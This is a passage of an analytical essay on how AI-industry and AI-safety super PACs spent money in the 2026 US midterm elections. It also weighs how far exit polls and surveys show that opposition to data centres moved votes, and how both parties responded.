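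The industry's money probably does not explain Bores's four-point loss, because outside spending on the two sides was nearly equal. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg provided at least $10 million in support for Lasher, for a total of about $18 million. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that groups favouring AI safety spent over $19 million for Bores. More than $13 million of that came from a Public First committee, $3.3 million from a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from one backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism.

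Bores was also an underdog from the start. Lasher had the support of the governor and of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman he had once worked for. When Leading the Future entered the race, Bores had a 10% chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi, and Lasher had 61%. By the day before the vote, Bores had risen to 31% and Lasher to 68%. Bores's rise fits the view that the attacks helped him by attracting sympathetic press coverage, but it also fits the simpler explanation that his own supporters had spent millions introducing him to voters.

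Manhattan Democrats who wanted strict AI rules could have voted for either Lasher or his opponent. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from "either" of the AI companies interested in the race.

The race may have affected donors more than voters. The employees objected to it before Brockman changed his mind. In October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't donate again. A new super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, had formed in June to oppose the industry's groups.

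### Why little money went to the general election

The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to the Intercept's analysis in HR NEWS. By late October, Public First had spent $1.1 million on the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million, including about $2.3 million (31%) on competitive races, and still had $34 million in the bank.

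The Intercept attributes the retreat to the unpopularity of AI and data centres. That could explain why an industry group became cautious, but Public First, whose cause was popular, held back even more. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, Leading the Future instead said that money had more effect in primaries, where it could make candidates better known and influence their approach to AI policy.

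That reason is plausible for both networks. Voters in a primary can't use party labels to choose between candidates, so an unfamiliar name hurts a candidate more. In November, most people vote for their party whatever they see on television. A group that backs one party's candidate in a close general election also risks angering the other party, and both networks wanted allies in each. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which usually means votes from both parties.

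The industry remained partly involved in the general election. Build American AI, a group linked to Leading the Future, spent over $5 million on advertisements about data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The Ohio advertisements praised the electricians and engineers who build the centres. Because these advertisements didn't endorse a candidate, counts of candidate spending exclude them.

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won several early primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* lists victories in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois. One of the winners was Laurie Buckhout, who defeated a crowded Republican field with the help of six-figure advertising. According to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, the network spent more than $500,000 each on Buckhout and Aaron Flint in Montana, but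 both lost in November. Trump had endorsed Flint before the primary, so the network's money may not have won him that contest either.

The network's most expensive failure was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, who had taken over her late brother Lindsey's Senate seat in July, lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Leading the Future and a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*.

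A national shift explains much of that defeat. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big* (2026) reports that women moved 13 points towards Democratic House candidates compared with 2024, and men moved 16. A similar shift in South Carolina would have cut an 18-point Republican lead to about 3 or 4 points. Graham would still have won, so something else must have mattered too, possibly her support for data centres, an opponent's advertisement about who was funding her, or her three months in office.

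Public First's results also followed the national trend. Several Republicans it supported lost, and its Democratic winners included Manny Rutinel, an author of Colorado's AI law, and California's Scott Wiener. More voters agreed with Public First's message, but the election also favoured Democratic candidates whatever their views on AI.

### What the exit polls can and can't show

In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called data centres either crucial (23%) or a major factor (33%) in their vote for Congress. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. About two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

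The 56% doesn't show that AI changed how people voted, because voters could call any number of issues a major factor. Someone who chose a candidate because of prices could also have called data centres a major factor. In CBS News's exit poll, majorities of young voters, women and Latinos called the cost of living crucial. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, with most voters disapproving of his tariffs and of military action against Iran. A Wisconsin voter poll mentioned in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

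Most Republicans opposed having a new data centre nearby, yet they mostly voted for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). This is a clearer reason to doubt that opposition to data centres changed how people voted. Opponents of data centres did mostly vote Democratic, but Trump had strongly supported data centres, so some people may have opposed them because they already disliked him.

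An August survey of 1,000 American adults helps show how much party alone could explain. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities. Among these opponents, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican.

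If Democrats, independents and Republicans each made up a third of the sample, the opponents would be 39% Democrats (0.76 ÷ 1.95), 34% independents and 27% Republicans. If Democrats and Republicans all voted for their own party and independents split evenly, Democrats would lead by 12 points among opponents, even if nobody chose a candidate because of data centres. That is about half the lead in the survey. Independents, who turned against Republicans nationally, probably account for some of the rest. KJZZ reports that Republicans won only 38% of them.

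The survey team adjusted more carefully for party, ideology and demographics, and still found that opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats. This makes it more plausible that opposition to data centres has some effect on votes. However, a Republican who had lost faith in Trump over prices might also have lost faith in his data centre policy, and adjusting for party wouldn't account for that. A better study would have interviewed the same people before and after a data centre became an issue in their area, then compared them with similar people elsewhere.

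Local ballot measures are better evidence of what people wanted, because voters decided the issue directly. By one count, they approved restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 contests across 10 states. Ohio held 21 of the 41. Other trackers reported different counts while results were still coming in.

People can oppose a data centre without supporting AI safety regulation. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed general distrust of AI or the industry. Someone worried about their water supply might be satisfied if the company built elsewhere, but an audit of its models wouldn't address that concern.

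### How both parties responded

Before November, the committee that runs the Republicans' Senate campaigns warned that data centres were an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, the party's candidate in Ohio. The party also asked AI companies for help, according to TechRadar's *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had made data centres central to his campaign.

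Some Republicans turned against data centres late in the campaign. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development, announced that it would stop issuing permits for them. Attorney General Ken Paxton also came out against them. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who told voters it was a pause "in name only", and Paxton lost the race for the Senate. Voters may not have believed the change, or they may have voted on other issues.

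Trump, by contrast, wrote that communities had no reason to reject data centres unless they wanted to be "backwards and poor". Insulting opponents in this way is likely to add a symbolic threat to a dispute about water and electricity. Days after the election, he threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the "beat China" message had failed to resonate where the party needed it. Her account is compatible with the experiments by Veitch and colleagues on fear of a rival's AI, since people may worry about China in general and still not want a data centre nearby. But Joynes was giving her professional impression, and the exit polls described here didn't test the message.

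Democrats saw the result as permission to be tougher on the industry. Greg Casar, who chairs the House progressives, wanted the new Democratic majority to protect people from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia criticised technology leaders for building bunkers while they warn of human extinction.

This enthusiasm could make AI more partisan. *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that when Newsweek scored members of Congress on data centres, the average Republican leaned towards support and the average Democrat towards scepticism. Groups critical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. If voters keep hearing about AI rules from one party, Republicans who now favour the rules may start to see them as the other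 party's project.

So far, Republican voters have not rejected the concerns behind the rules. In the poll by Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, majorities of Republicans in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by Public First, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Republicans might judge a narrow bill like this more fairly coming from a member of their own party than from Casar, though Trump could still veto it.
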